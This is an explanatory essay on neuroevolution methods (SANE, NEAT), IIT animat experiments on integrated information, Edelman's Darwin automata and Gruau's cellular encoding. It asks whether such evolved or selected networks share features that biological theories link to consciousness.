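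This scoring rewards units that specialize in different things. Suppose that balancing a pole takes one unit that reacts when the pole leans left and another that reacts when it leans right. If the left units multiply, many random networks will contain several of them and no right unit. Those networks drop the pole, which lowers the left units' average score. The rarer right units more often end up in networks that have both kinds, so they score better and spread. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with standard evolutionary search, which tends to fill the population with near-copies of one solution. SANE's population stays varied, so crossover can still produce new kinds of unit late in the search.

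Moriarty and Miikkulainen found that SANE learned to balance a single pole 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, an established reinforcement learning method. It was twice as fast as Q-learning, another such method, and GENITOR, which evolves whole networks. On the easier version of the two-pole task, however, SANE needed 12,600 evaluations, more than three times as many as ESP, which improved on SANE by keeping a separate population for each position in the network.

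SANE is closer than NEAT to competition among living neurons because its individual units compete. But they compete for places in a population of fixed size and don't use anything up while they run, and a unit does well by improving the networks it joins. In trophic competition, a neuron that takes up more of the survival factor leaves less for its neighbours.

### What dies, and by whose standard

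In both algorithms, a genome dies when the program does not copy or keep it. NEAT discards the weakest genomes in each species and then replaces the whole population with the offspring of the rest, except that it copies the best network of each larger species unchanged. Most successful networks therefore disappear too, and only their genes survive, in their offspring. SANE overwrites a losing unit's entry in the population.

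All of this happens between tests. Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008), in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, point out that individual solutions do not change during evaluation. A network that drops both poles ends its trial with every unit intact, unlike a neuron deprived of nerve growth factor. SANE's score for each unit does not give the unit anything at stake, because the score is an entry in the program's records that has no effect on how the unit works, and nothing the unit does serves to keep it going.

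The standard of success is also the designer's. On the harder pole task, a network could keep the poles in the air by jerking the cart rapidly back and forth, without working out the missing velocities. Gruau and colleagues did not want that solution, so they wrote a new fitness function that rewarded steadiness, and Stanley and Miikkulainen adopted it:

$$F = 0.1\,f_1 + 0.9\,f_2$$

Here *f*₁ is the fraction of 1,000 time steps for which the poles stay up. *f*₂ is zero for a network that fails within the first 100 steps, and otherwise increases as the cart and the long pole move less during the last 100 steps. Nine tenths of the weight therefore goes to how steadily the network balances the poles. Similarly, in the Go experiments, Richards and colleagues counted excessively long games as losses to discourage pointless play.

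The fact that a designer sets the standard for selection doesn't by itself settle whether a network has experience. Dog breeders also choose which animals reproduce, and nobody thinks this makes dogs less conscious. But a dog also has to keep its body within limits that no breeder chose. The networks in NEAT and SANE have no such limits, so on the list of six features they lack a standard of survival of their own. They also don't produce or maintain any of their parts. Some NEAT networks have recurrent connections that carry activity from one time step to the next, but this is far from the brain-wide rhythms that Godfrey-Smith has in mind.

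### Neuroevolution in 2025 and 2026

Later work on neuroevolution includes HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that computes the weights of a much larger one, and experiments that evolve simulated animals to measure how integrated their networks become.

Neuroevolution has also become a tool for studying real brains. *Neuroevolution insights into biological neural computation* (Miikkulainen, 2025), a review in *Science*, looks at what evolved networks can suggest about the structure, function and origins of neural circuits. Its unifying idea is optimisation under environmental constraints, and it proposes the evolution of language as a grand challenge. Cognizant, where Miikkulainen leads AI research, explains that deep learning can model neural activity and behaviour but doesn't show why particular structures evolved. Researchers can instead evolve networks under different conditions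 and see which conditions produce a structure like the brain's. Experimenters can then test the resulting hypothesis in animals. This use of neuroevolution needs only a good model of the brain, so it could succeed whether or not the evolved networks share the features that biological naturalists care about.

*Neuroevolution: Harnessing Creativity in AI Agent Design*, a textbook on the field, came out in 2026. Miikkulainen recommends the open-access edition, along with its exercises and demonstrations.

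Some researchers now use evolution strategies, a related family of methods, to tune large language models, the networks behind chatbots. The program makes *n* copies of the model and adds small random changes to the weights of each. It scores the copies on a task and then moves the original weights *w* towards the changes that scored well:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

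*ε*ᵢ is the random direction of change for copy *i*, *σ* the size of the changes, *F*ᵢ the copy's score, and *α* the size of the step. Like other neuroevolution methods, this one needs no gradient. The number of units stays the same, and the units don't compete with each other.

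## Evolved agents whose brains were measured for integration

NEAT and SANE score a network only by how well it does its task. Two groups of researchers have also measured how strongly the parts of an evolved brain depend on one another. Their interest came from integrated information theory (IIT), in which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies consciousness with a certain kind of dependence among a system's parts.

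### How IIT defines integration

Supporters of IIT begin with features that they find in every experience, as Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. One is that an experience is a single whole, so nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half. Supporters then work out what a physical system would need to have matching features, describing the system only by how its parts affect one another.

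Suppose that a system has four elements, each either on or off, and so 16 possible states. An investigator puts it into every state in turn and records what happens next. The resulting table of probabilities shows how the current state of any element limits what the system could have been doing a moment ago and what it can do next. For example, an AND gate switches on only if both its inputs were on. If it is on now, three of the four possible combinations of inputs are ruled out. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, writes this "cause information" as

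$$ci(m_t) = D\big(\,p(z_{t-1} \mid m_t),\; p(z_{t-1})\,\big)$$

where *m* is the current state of an element or group of elements, *z* is the state of the whole system one step earlier, and *D* is the distance between two probability distributions. The second distribution treats all earlier states as equally likely. A similar formula covers effects on the next step.

The investigator then divides the system in two, replaces the signals that cross the division with noise, and measures how much these causes and effects change. Phi (Φ) is the amount of change under the division that changes them least. In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, no signals travel back from C, so blocking that direction changes nothing and phi is zero. If A and B affect each other, phi can be above zero.

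Finally, the investigator repeats this for every subset of elements, and the subset with the highest phi is the main complex. According to IIT, the main complex is what has the experience, and its amount of integrated information is the amount of consciousness. Tononi and his colleagues have revised the mathematics several times, so values of phi from different papers are not always comparable.

### Crossing a maze

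In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues evolved simulated agents, or animats, to cross a maze. Each brain had six sensors, four internal elements and two motors. These elements are logic gates that are either on or off, and they don't add up weighted inputs as the units in earlier sections do. The maze was a series of walls, each with one door. A signal in the doorway indicated whether the next door lay to the right, but it vanished as soon as the animat left, so the animat had to remember it.

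The researchers ran evolution 64 times, with 300 animats and 50,000 generations in each run. They used an early version of phi:

$$\Phi = \sum_k H(M^k_t \mid M^k_{t+1}) - H(X_t \mid X_{t+1})$$

*X* is the state of the whole brain and *M*ᵏ is the state of part *k*. *H* is the uncertainty that remains about a state once the next state is known. Phi is large if the parts, considered separately, leave much more uncertainty than the whole brain does. The program chose the division of the brain that made phi smallest, after correcting for the size of the parts.

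At the end of the runs, phi in the main complex had a rank correlation of 0.937 with fitness, where 1 would mean that a run with higher phi always had higher fitness. The correlation was only 0.63 for the information that the sensors carried about the motors' next state. The best animat reached 88 per cent of the maximum score, while a hand-written controller reached 93 per cent.

However, the runs fell into two groups, depending on whether the animats had evolved to use the doorway signal. Using the signal took just one bit of memory, so that single step may explain much of the correlation. Edlund and colleagues also report that networks with high phi were hard to evolve. The main complex usually contained only sensors and motors. Under later versions of IIT, a sensor that receives nothing from the rest of the brain cannot belong to a complex.

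### Catching and avoiding blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, used a later version of phi and compared tasks that required different amounts of memory. Their animats had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements. Blocks fell one at a time while drifting left or right, and the animat had to catch some sizes and avoid others. A sensor switched on when a block was directly above it. The animat was three squares wide with a gap between its sensors, so only a block at least three squares wide could switch on both at once.

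Each run started with 100 animats whose brains had no connections. Each animat's genome specified its brain's logic gates and wiring. Mutations could change, duplicate or delete parts of the genome, so these brains, unlike NEAT networks, could lose structure as well as gain it. An animat's fitness was the share of 128 blocks that it handled correctly, and fitter animats were more likely to leave copies. In each of 50 runs per task, the researchers traced one animat's ancestors back to the start after 60,000 generations and measured their brains every 512 generations.

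Besides phi, the researchers counted what IIT calls concepts. A concept is an element or group of elements whose state limits the brain's past and future states in a way that its parts, taken separately, do not. Four hidden elements can form at most 2⁴ − 1 = 15 concepts. A brain can have concepts even if its phi is zero.

Task 1 needs the least memory, because one reading of the sensors can reveal a large block and the animat only has to compare two moments to see which way the block is moving. In Task 2, neither size can switch on both sensors, so the animat also needs memory to judge size. Task 3 has four sizes but needs about as much memory as Task 2. In Task 4, every block can switch on both sensors, and the animat has to combine at least three earlier moments.

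| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes to catch | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 |
| Sizes to avoid | 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Average final fitness | 94.2% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 79.5% |
| Runs with a perfect final score | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of concepts with fitness | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of phi with fitness | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
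| Best fitness with a phi of zero | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 89.8% |

On average, animats evolved more concepts and higher phi in Tasks 2, 3 and 4 than in Task 1. The seven best runs of Task 4, which matched the average fitness of Task 1, had higher phi than the runs of any other task. The best animat in Task 4 handled 125 of the 128 blocks correctly and had an average phi of 1.13. One integrated animat with a perfect score in Task 1 had a phi of only 0.10.

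The correlations between phi and fitness are much lower than the 0.937 from the maze, but Albantakis and colleagues followed each line of ancestors through time and averaged the results over 50 lines, whereas the maze figure comes from comparing the end points of separate runs. In Task 1, measures of the main complex rose significantly with fitness in only 12 of the 50 lines, compared with 33 in Task 4.

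The researchers also made Task 1 harder without changing the blocks. When they disabled one sensor, average fitness fell to 82.8 per cent, but the animats evolved more concepts and higher phi than those with two sensors. An animat with one sensor has to work out a block's size from a sequence of readings, so it needs more memory. Disabling one motor also raised phi.

Noisy sensors had a weaker effect. When each sensor had a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, the animats were no more integrated on average than those that evolved without noise. The 20 lines that coped best with the noise had more concepts than the noise-free animats. Their main complexes also tended to be larger, but that difference was not statistically significant.

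### Successful brains with a phi of zero

Of the 13 runs that ended with a perfect score in Task 1, seven produced brains with a phi of zero. These brains had two hidden elements, each with a connection back to itself, but no loop between them. A self-connection lets an element remember its previous state, but IIT doesn't count it as integration because a single element cannot be divided. In one of these runs, the animats' brains had become integrated by generation 9,216 but had lost this integration by generation 13,824, and their score jumped as a result.

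In principle, a brain with a phi of zero can solve any of the tasks if it has enough elements and time. It can pass each sensor reading along a chain of elements, which keeps earlier readings available. But four hidden elements make only a short chain. Feedback lets a few elements do more. In Task 4, all eight lines that scored above 90 per cent had an integrated main complex.

Selection therefore favoured memory, and it favoured integration where feedback was the easiest way to get that memory from very few elements. This is narrower than the claim that fitter brains are more integrated. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, suggest that limits on energy and wiring may have favoured integration in real brains in a similar way. That is plausible, but an animat has no penalty for using an extra element. The researchers set the limit at four, so the experiments don't show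 how strongly natural limits would favour integration in an animal.

Integrated brains may also have spread partly because more of the possible solutions are integrated. Across all generations, the animats with perfect scores on Task 1 had 341 different tables of state changes with phi above zero and 60 with a phi of zero. Mutations could turn one integrated solution into another without lowering the score. Albantakis and colleagues expect this variety to help populations adapt when their environment changes, but they left testing this to later experiments.

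*A Tale of Two Animats* compares two animats with perfect scores in Task 1, one with an integrated brain and one whose brain has a phi of zero, and asks whether either has goals. An observer can say that both try to catch small blocks, because the researchers selected them for catching them. Albantakis argues that a goal can mean something to the system itself only if it is part of the system's internal causes and effects. The brain with a phi of zero is just a series of switches. The integrated brain contains two elements that affect each other, but these can make at most three distinctions, perhaps including something like "same" or "different". Nothing in either brain, then, seems to correspond to "food" and "danger", Albantakis's names for the blocks.

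Like the networks in NEAT and SANE, animats have no standard of survival of their own, since catching the wrong block only lowers their score. High phi wouldn't give them the large-scale activity Godfrey-Smith has in mind, because IIT is about what elements can do to one another. IIT's supporters predict that a brain could be conscious while its neurons are silent, as long as they could still fire.

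*Evolution*, from the Center for Sleep and Consciousness, lists several later animat studies. In a 2018 study, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis evolved animats in groups of different sizes and examined how group size affected the complexity of their brains.

### The animat and the computer running it

The researchers calculated phi from each animat's table of state changes, as if every element were a separate physical part, but the animats were computer programs. According to IIT, whether anything has an experience depends on the physical causes and effects in the computer, which can be quite different from those in the network it simulates.

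*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer that simulates a system of four elements, about the size of an animat's hidden layer. The computer has 117 elements, including a clock, a program store and four registers that hold the simulated states. It takes eight steps to calculate each change of state, and its registers go through the same sequence of states as the original system.

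The four original elements form a single complex with a high phi for its size. The computer simulating them has no integration as a whole, and breaks up into 24 small complexes with very little in each. When the researchers gave it a different four-element system to simulate, the causal structure of the simulated system changed a great deal, but the computer's barely changed. Treating groups of the computer's components as larger elements didn't restore the missing structure, because all signals still had to pass through a few central bottlenecks.

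By this reasoning, the phi of 1.13 in Task 4 is the value a physical circuit with that animat's wiring would have, not the phi of anything that existed during the experiment. Sixty thousand generations of selection changed the simulated wiring but not the computer's. The calculation covers only a very simple computer, and Findlay's group extends the result to larger ones by arguing that the same bottlenecks remain at any size.

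IIT doesn't require living material for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a silicon brain would count as conscious if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse neuromorphic hardware, which copies some of the brain's parallel organisation and has no central bottleneck. If an animat ran on a chip with one physical part for each element, its phi could be real by IIT's standard. The animat would still have nothing at stake and would not produce its own parts, so a biological naturalist would have little reason to think it conscious.

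### An objection from identical behaviour

These results matter for consciousness only if phi measures it. *The unfolding argument* challenges that assumption. For any network with feedback, one can build a network without feedback that responds to inputs in the same way. Wherever the original stores something in a loop, the new network passes it along a chain, with one element for each time step. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out the version of IIT behind the block-catching experiments, includes such a pair. The two networks behave the same way for at least four time steps, but only the one with feedback has a phi above zero.

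Scientists find out whether people are conscious of something mainly from what people say and do. If two systems would give identical reports in every experiment, no report could show that only one of them is conscious. IIT still treats them differently, so the critics conclude that it is either false or impossible to test.

Tononi and Boly reply that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If consciousness is defined as whatever produces certain behaviour, systems that behave identically must be equally conscious. They instead define consciousness by what people find when they examine their own experience, so internal organisation could matter too. They propose to test IIT in humans first and then apply it to other systems.

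Some human evidence fits IIT. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet people can be conscious without it, which IIT's supporters explain by the weak links between its modules. The complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse also distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well. But Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that many newer theories claim to explain the same balance of integration and variety in brain activity. The human evidence also comes from cases where behaviour or reports differ at some point, so it gives little guidance about two systems whose behaviour and reports never differ. Tononi and Boly have shown that the objection isn't decisive, but they haven't provided a test that would answer it.

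According to IIT's critics, the animats' phi measures feedback and memory and has no special link to experience. Even if IIT is right that phi measures consciousness, the computers that ran the animats had almost none of it.

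## Edelman's Darwin automata

The biologist Gerald Edelman won a Nobel Prize for research on antibodies, the proteins with which immune cells recognise invaders. An immune system contains many different cells before any infection, and the ones that happen to fit an invader multiply. Edelman thought that brains also work by selecting from variety that already exists. His group tested the idea with the Darwin automata, a series of simulated creatures and robots. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) describes the first three, beginning with Darwin I, a study of pattern recognition. Giulio Tononi helped to create the robot Darwin IV while working with Edelman at The Neurosciences Institute, before he developed integrated information theory.

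A Darwin automaton's connections change while it is running, unlike those in NEAT, SANE and the animat experiments.

### Selection within one brain

Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection opposes the view that the brain receives ready-made information and follows instructions for handling it. Edelman (1993) points out in *Neural Darwinism* that a newborn animal meets a world without labels and has to find out which things belong together. Brains of the same species also differ far more than an engineer would tolerate in a machine. Edelman argues that this variation is essential because it gives selection something to act on.

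Some of the selection happens during development. As neurons divide, move, connect and die, they form neuronal groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected cells. No two groups are quite alike, and Edelman calls the collection the primary repertoire. Experience then strengthens some synapses and weakens others without much change to the anatomy. Groups that responded well become more likely to respond next time, and these make up the secondary repertoire.

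The brain also has to coordinate its many maps, areas that each handle something different, such as colour or movement. Edelman proposed that it does this through re-entry, a continuous exchange of signals in both directions along many parallel connections. When a red ball rolls past, groups of neurons in the colour and movement maps are active together, and some connections between them get stronger. Edelman distinguishes re-entry from feedback, which corrects errors and has a defined input and output. In one of his team's simulations, re-entry among nine visual areas was enough to tell apart two or more objects in the same scene, without a master area to combine the results.

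Some of the evidence for neuronal groups comes from cats. When a cat saw a moving bar, neighbouring neurons in its visual cortex fired together about 40 times a second. Similar stimuli also produced matching rhythms in the two halves of the brain, but the rhythms no longer matched after experimenters cut the fibres between the halves. This is good evidence that two-way connections synchronise distant neurons, but it doesn't show that the groups arose by selection.

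### Darwin III and its values

Darwin III was a simulated, stationary creature with a movable eye and a four-jointed arm. Its programmers specified its anatomy but did not tell it how to follow or reach for objects. At first its arm moved in all directions. With experience, it learned to follow moving objects with its eye and touch them with its arm.

This learning depended on what Edelman calls values, built-in preferences that stand in for the results of evolution. One of them amounts to "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever something strongly stimulated the centre of the eye, the program strengthened the synapses that had recently been active, since they might have caused the eye movement that brought the object into view. This did not require measuring how far the eye was off target. When the researchers removed the value networks, Darwin III's behaviour never settled into anything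 useful.

The researchers also gave Darwin III eight trials with each of 55 objects. It put the bumpy, striped objects in one class and all the rest in another. No two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, because each started with different random numbers.

### Darwin IV and the NOMAD robot

Edelman worried that his group might have unintentionally made things too easy for Darwin III, since it had designed both the automaton's brain and its world. In 1992 the group therefore connected a simulated nervous system, Darwin IV, to a real robot. NOMAD (Neurally Organized Multiply Adaptive Device) was a metre tall and had wheels, a camera and a snout with an electromagnet. The nervous system ran on a supercomputer, which exchanged radio signals with the robot.

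Darwin IV started with some reflexes and a few ways of moving in response to its sensors. Training combined these into more complex behaviour. Darwin IV learned to track a light moving along a random path, and to approach coloured blocks and bring them to a home position.

Darwin IV's snout could detect whether a block conducted electricity, and contact with a block could produce a value signal. The signal strengthened synapses that had just been active, including some that responded to how the block looked. After a series of contacts, Darwin IV could sort the blocks by how much light they reflected, wherever they lay. When the researchers cut or interfered with the value circuits, it did not sort them.

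### Darwin VII learns which blocks taste bad

Edelman's *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007) gives the equations for Darwin VII, a later machine that learned a similar task. It moved around an enclosure containing six-centimetre metal cubes. Cubes with stripes on top gave off a high tone and conducted electricity well, which the researchers defined as a good taste. Cubes with blobs on top gave off a lower tone and conducted poorly, which they defined as a bad taste.

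The nervous system had 19,556 units and about 450,000 connections. Each unit stood for the average activity of roughly 100 real neurons over a fifth of a second. These were the main areas, leaving out inhibitory units:

| Simulated area | Units | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 4,096 | One unit for each point of the picture |
| Feature detectors | 12,288 | Respond to blobs, horizontal lines or vertical lines |
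| Higher visual area | 784 | Learns combinations of visual features |
| Ears | 128 | Respond to tones of different pitch |
| Higher auditory area | 784 | Learns patterns of sound |
| Taste | 36 | Half respond to good conductors, half to poor ones |
| Motor areas | 36 | Half trigger approach, half trigger avoidance |
| Visual tracking | 400 | Steers the robot towards bright objects |
| Value | 4 | Signals that something important has happened |

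At first, only taste was strong enough to make the robot approach or avoid a block, so it had to pick up a block before it could respond correctly. Suppose that it picks up one with blobs. The bad taste activates the avoidance units and also the value area, whose effect on learning builds up and fades over nine steps of the simulation, or nearly two seconds. Units that respond to blobs and to the lower tone are active at about the same time. The program changes the connection from unit *j* to unit *i* by

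$$\Delta c_{ij} = V\,\big[\,\eta\, h(s_i, s_j) - \varepsilon\,(c_{ij} - c_{ij}^{0})\,\big]$$

where *V* depends on the value area, *s* is a unit's activity, and *η* and *ε* are constants. The function *h* depends on both units' activity. It is positive if the receiving unit's activity is above a certain threshold, and negative if it is weaker. The connections from blobs and the lower tone to the avoidance units therefore get stronger. After several such blocks, the sight or sound of one is enough to make the robot back away.

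Good and bad tastes both activate the value area, so *V* controls how much the robot learns from an event but doesn't indicate whether the event was good or bad. That information comes from the separate taste and motor units, so the value signal isn't a simple form of pleasure or pain.

The researchers trained seven versions of Darwin VII with the same body and general anatomy but different random connections. After ten blocks of each kind, the group responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. A larger successor, Darwin X, had 100,000 units and 1.5 million connections and learned to find a hidden platform using landmarks on the walls. Its median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four. Krichmar (2018), in *Neurorobotics*, recalls that all nine versions solved the task, each in a different way. Some went straight to the platform, while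 others bounced off walls on the way.

Krichmar, who worked on both machines, also recalls that audiences kept asking why Darwin VII needed so many neurons when a far smaller network could do the same. He answers that a model of the brain must preserve its anatomy, and that vision alone needs many units. The camera image and feature detectors do account for more than four fifths of Darwin VII's units. The robot's success shows that a network with a roughly brain-like layout can learn this way, but gives no reason to think the task requires one.

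### Competition without losers

In Darwin VII, connections that change without a value signal compete, because the program rescales all the connections onto a unit so that the squares of their strengths add up to one. One connection can therefore strengthen only if others weaken. But the units use up nothing as they run, and they never divide or die. If a value-dependent connection gets no reinforcement, the last term of the learning rule pulls it back towards its original strength, *c*⁰, whereas a neuron deprived of the nerve growth factor it needs dies.

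The robot also didn't depend on its blocks to keep running, since a good taste did not charge its battery. Edelman acknowledges that the values are arbitrary. A preference for sweet food persists in animals because it helped their ancestors survive, whereas the researchers decided that metal which conducts well should taste good to Darwin VII. The value system lets the robot assess its own behaviour without an outside teacher, which NEAT and SANE networks can't do, but it doesn't give the robot its own standard of survival.

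### Whether selection needs copying

Francis Crick objected that Edelman's theory had little to do with natural selection. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) trace the dispute in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*. Crick accepted that strengthening a connection could count as selection, but argued that learning in almost any neural network would then count too. He also thought that the groups in one of Edelman's simulations had emerged from connections so tangled that it made more sense to talk of groups forming than of selection among them. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod disagreed, comparing an organism's reproductive success to a group's probability of responding again to the same stimulus.

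Edelman himself wrote that evolution works by differential reproduction and the brain by differential amplification, so he never claimed that groups copy themselves. Whether amplification counts as selection depends on the definition. Fernando and colleagues show that it does under a very general one, which the population geneticist George Price expressed as

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

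Here *z* is some trait, *w* is fitness, and the bars mark averages. The first term on the right is the effect of selection, and the second covers changes in the trait itself. Suppose there are two equally strong groups, one that turns the eye towards a light (*z* = 1) and one that doesn't (*z* = 0). Experience multiplies the first group's strength by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5. The average fitness is 1 and the covariance is 0.25, so the average trait rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although neither group has copied itself. Price's definition is broad enough to cover someone choosing a radio station by turning a dial.

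The biologist John Maynard Smith defined units of evolution more strictly, as things that multiply, pass on their characteristics, and sometimes vary in the process. Neuronal groups don't multiply, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* makes the related criticism that the theory originally described only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution repeats the cycle.

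The difference also affects what a system can find. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry, 2008) compares Edelman's groups to climbers who each feel their own way uphill. A group that changes for the worse may lose its earlier, better form. Copying leaves the original intact while the copy varies, and it can spread a good solution to places that had a bad one. This matters most when there are too many possibilities to try. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins 100 amino acids long, so no collection could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

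Fernando and colleagues therefore ask whether groups of neurons could copy one another. In their model, each neuron in a parent layer strongly drives a matching neuron in a child layer. When parent neuron A makes parent neuron B fire, their counterparts in the child layer fire in the same order. A common learning rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, so the child layer gradually develops the same connections as the parent layer.

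This simple version copied a chain of 50 neurons without error in 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but it made mistakes with some patterns of only three neurons. If A drove B and B drove C, it might add a direct connection from A to C, because A always fired before C. Fernando and colleagues added ways of correcting such errors and used the improved copying to evolve small networks. They present this as a hypothesis about brains, and in 2012 Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands still described finding real neuronal replicators as a challenge. Another model, in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, copies patterns of firing instead of wiring.

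Another reply to Crick is that Edelman's theory never needed a replicator. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* argues that it isn't a theory of evolution and requires only a repertoire of options from which the organism can choose. This seems right for the Darwin automata, which learned their tasks without copying anything. Crick had a good case against the name, but the lack of copying doesn't make the machines any less like brains, since mature neurons hardly ever reproduce either. A larger difference from brains is that the machines' units cannot starve.

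### Plans for a conscious artifact

Edelman's theory of consciousness builds on re-entry. It centers on the dynamic core, a changing pattern of activity sustained by re-entrant signals between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. *Consciousness and complexity* bases this hypothesis on Tononi and Edelman's observation that every experience is unified yet differs from a huge number of others. They inferred that the brain activity behind experience must be both integrated and highly varied. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, still ranked re-entry among the most important ways vertebrate brains integrate their activity.

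For a long time, Edelman did not want to build a conscious machine. Krichmar (2021), in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, reports that this changed at a meeting in 2006, when Edelman said, "I think the time has come to build a conscious artifact," and then listed ten steps, which Krichmar wrote down. Krichmar warns that he may misremember the discussion, and as far as he knows Edelman never published the list.

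The group had made some progress on the first four steps: re-entrant connections, a model of the thalamus and cortex, value systems, and a suitable body. Edelman wanted the body to be soft and able to sense its own position, which he thought would lead to a sense of self. The other steps were control of movement, learning that carries over to new situations, communication, thought, language, and a "kindergarten" where the machine would learn from a teacher. Communication mattered partly because no one could show that a machine was conscious unless it could report its own states accurately.

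In 2011, Edelman, Joseph Gally and the psychologist Bernard Baars wrote that there was enough evidence to consider designing and building a conscious artifact. Edelman's group made progress on learning sequences and on mental imagery after Krichmar left in 2008, but Krichmar knew of no system that combined all ten steps.

None of the steps requires the machine to be alive or its units to compete for survival. Krichmar's notes do include the phrase "minimum neurons necessary", which he thinks may refer to computing power or to energy limits on brains.

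Edelman nevertheless denied that the brain is a computer. He argued, for instance, that theories which treat the mind as software can't explain why brains use so many different chemical signals. One such signal is nitric oxide, which Godfrey-Smith uses as an example of how signalling and upkeep mix. Edelman's group had proposed that it matches local blood flow to neural activity, but they also simulated such a signal on a computer.

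In his 1992 review of Edelman's book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (*Review of Varela et al. & Edelman*), the philosopher Daniel Dennett writes that Edelman wrongly believed his simulations were not algorithms because they used pseudo-random numbers. A program that generates such numbers is still an algorithm. Dennett concludes that Edelman was "in spite of himself" a practitioner of strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough for a mind. He adds that Edelman was attacking a theory nobody held, in which the world is like a computer tape full of clearly labelled items.

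The best defense of Edelman is that simulating something on a computer doesn't imply that it is a computer. Meteorologists simulate storms without concluding that the atmosphere runs a program. Edelman described his simulations as tests of whether his theory was internally consistent, and they can serve that purpose whether or not brains are computers.

This answer works when the simulations are used as evidence about the brain, but it doesn't cover everything the robots did. Darwin IV really sorted blocks, so a program controlling a body was enough for at least that kind of categorisation. Edelman could accept this and still hold that consciousness needs something more. He would then have to explain what a conscious artifact must have that a simulated nervous system lacks, and the 2006 list contains no such requirement. It does include computer power among the practical requirements, which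 suggests that the group still expected to simulate the brain. If so, Dennett's complaint applies to the planned artifact even if it doesn't apply to the earlier research.

One possible answer is Anil Seth's view that such a machine would have to be alive. Seth joined Edelman's institute in 2001, and in *Darwin's neuroscientist* (2014) he calls Edelman his mentor.

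## Networks grown from a few cells

The builders of the Darwin automata decided how many units each area had and which areas to connect. A genome can't specify a brain in that much detail. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) point out that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections but only around 30,000 active genes to encode them. The genes must therefore hold rules for building a brain.

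Developmental encodings work similarly, and either evolution or gradient learning can adjust their growth instructions. A "cell" in these models is an element that can still divide. Like a unit, it is a record in a computer's memory.

### Gruau's tree of divisions

The computer scientist Frédéric Gruau developed cellular encoding in the early 1990s. In *Cellular Encoding for Interactive Evolutionary Robotics*, Gruau and Quatramaran explain that the method was meant only to solve problems with computers, not to model biology. The genome is a tree of instructions called a grammar tree. Development begins with a single cell that has the network's inputs on one side and its outputs on the other. Every cell carries a copy of the whole tree and a reading head that points to the cell's next instruction.

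The main instructions are two kinds of division. Sequential division (SEQ) puts the two child cells in a row. The front cell takes over the parent's incoming links, the back cell its outgoing links, and a new link runs from front to back. Parallel division (PAR) puts the children side by side. Each keeps all of the parent's links, but they are not linked to each other. After a division, one child continues along the left branch of the tree and the other along the right branch, so they can develop differently. Other instructions set weights and thresholds. A cell that finishes its branch loses its reading head and becomes a unit.

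### From XOR to parity

XOR is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Parity extends this to any number of inputs and gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network can find the parity of three inputs by taking the XOR of two and then the XOR of that result and the third. A genome that builds an XOR network can therefore build parity networks for more inputs if it has a way to repeat itself.

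Here is a simplified example. Each unit gives 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above its threshold, and 0 otherwise.

1. The starting cell divides in sequence into A, on the input side, and B, on the output side.
2. A divides in parallel. Its children become the input units *x*₁ and *x*₂.
3. B divides in sequence into C and D, and D becomes the output unit.
4. C divides in parallel into an OR unit with a threshold of 0.5 and an AND unit with a threshold of 1.5. Both receive *x*₁ and *x*₂ with weights of 1, and both send their results to D.
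5. D gives the OR unit a weight of 1 and the AND unit a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

If exactly one input is 1, only the OR unit is active, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, the OR and AND units cancel each other and the output is 0.

Now suppose that the cell due to become *x*₂ meets a recursive instruction, which sends its reading head back to the top of the tree. Instead of becoming an input unit, it carries out all the divisions again and grows into a second XOR network. This network has two input units of its own, and its output goes to the OR and AND units that *x*₂ would have served. The whole network now computes

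$$y = x_1 \oplus (x_2 \oplus x_3)$$

where ⊕ means XOR. For the inputs 1, 1 and 0, the inner network gives 1 and the outer one gives 0, which is correct because two is even.

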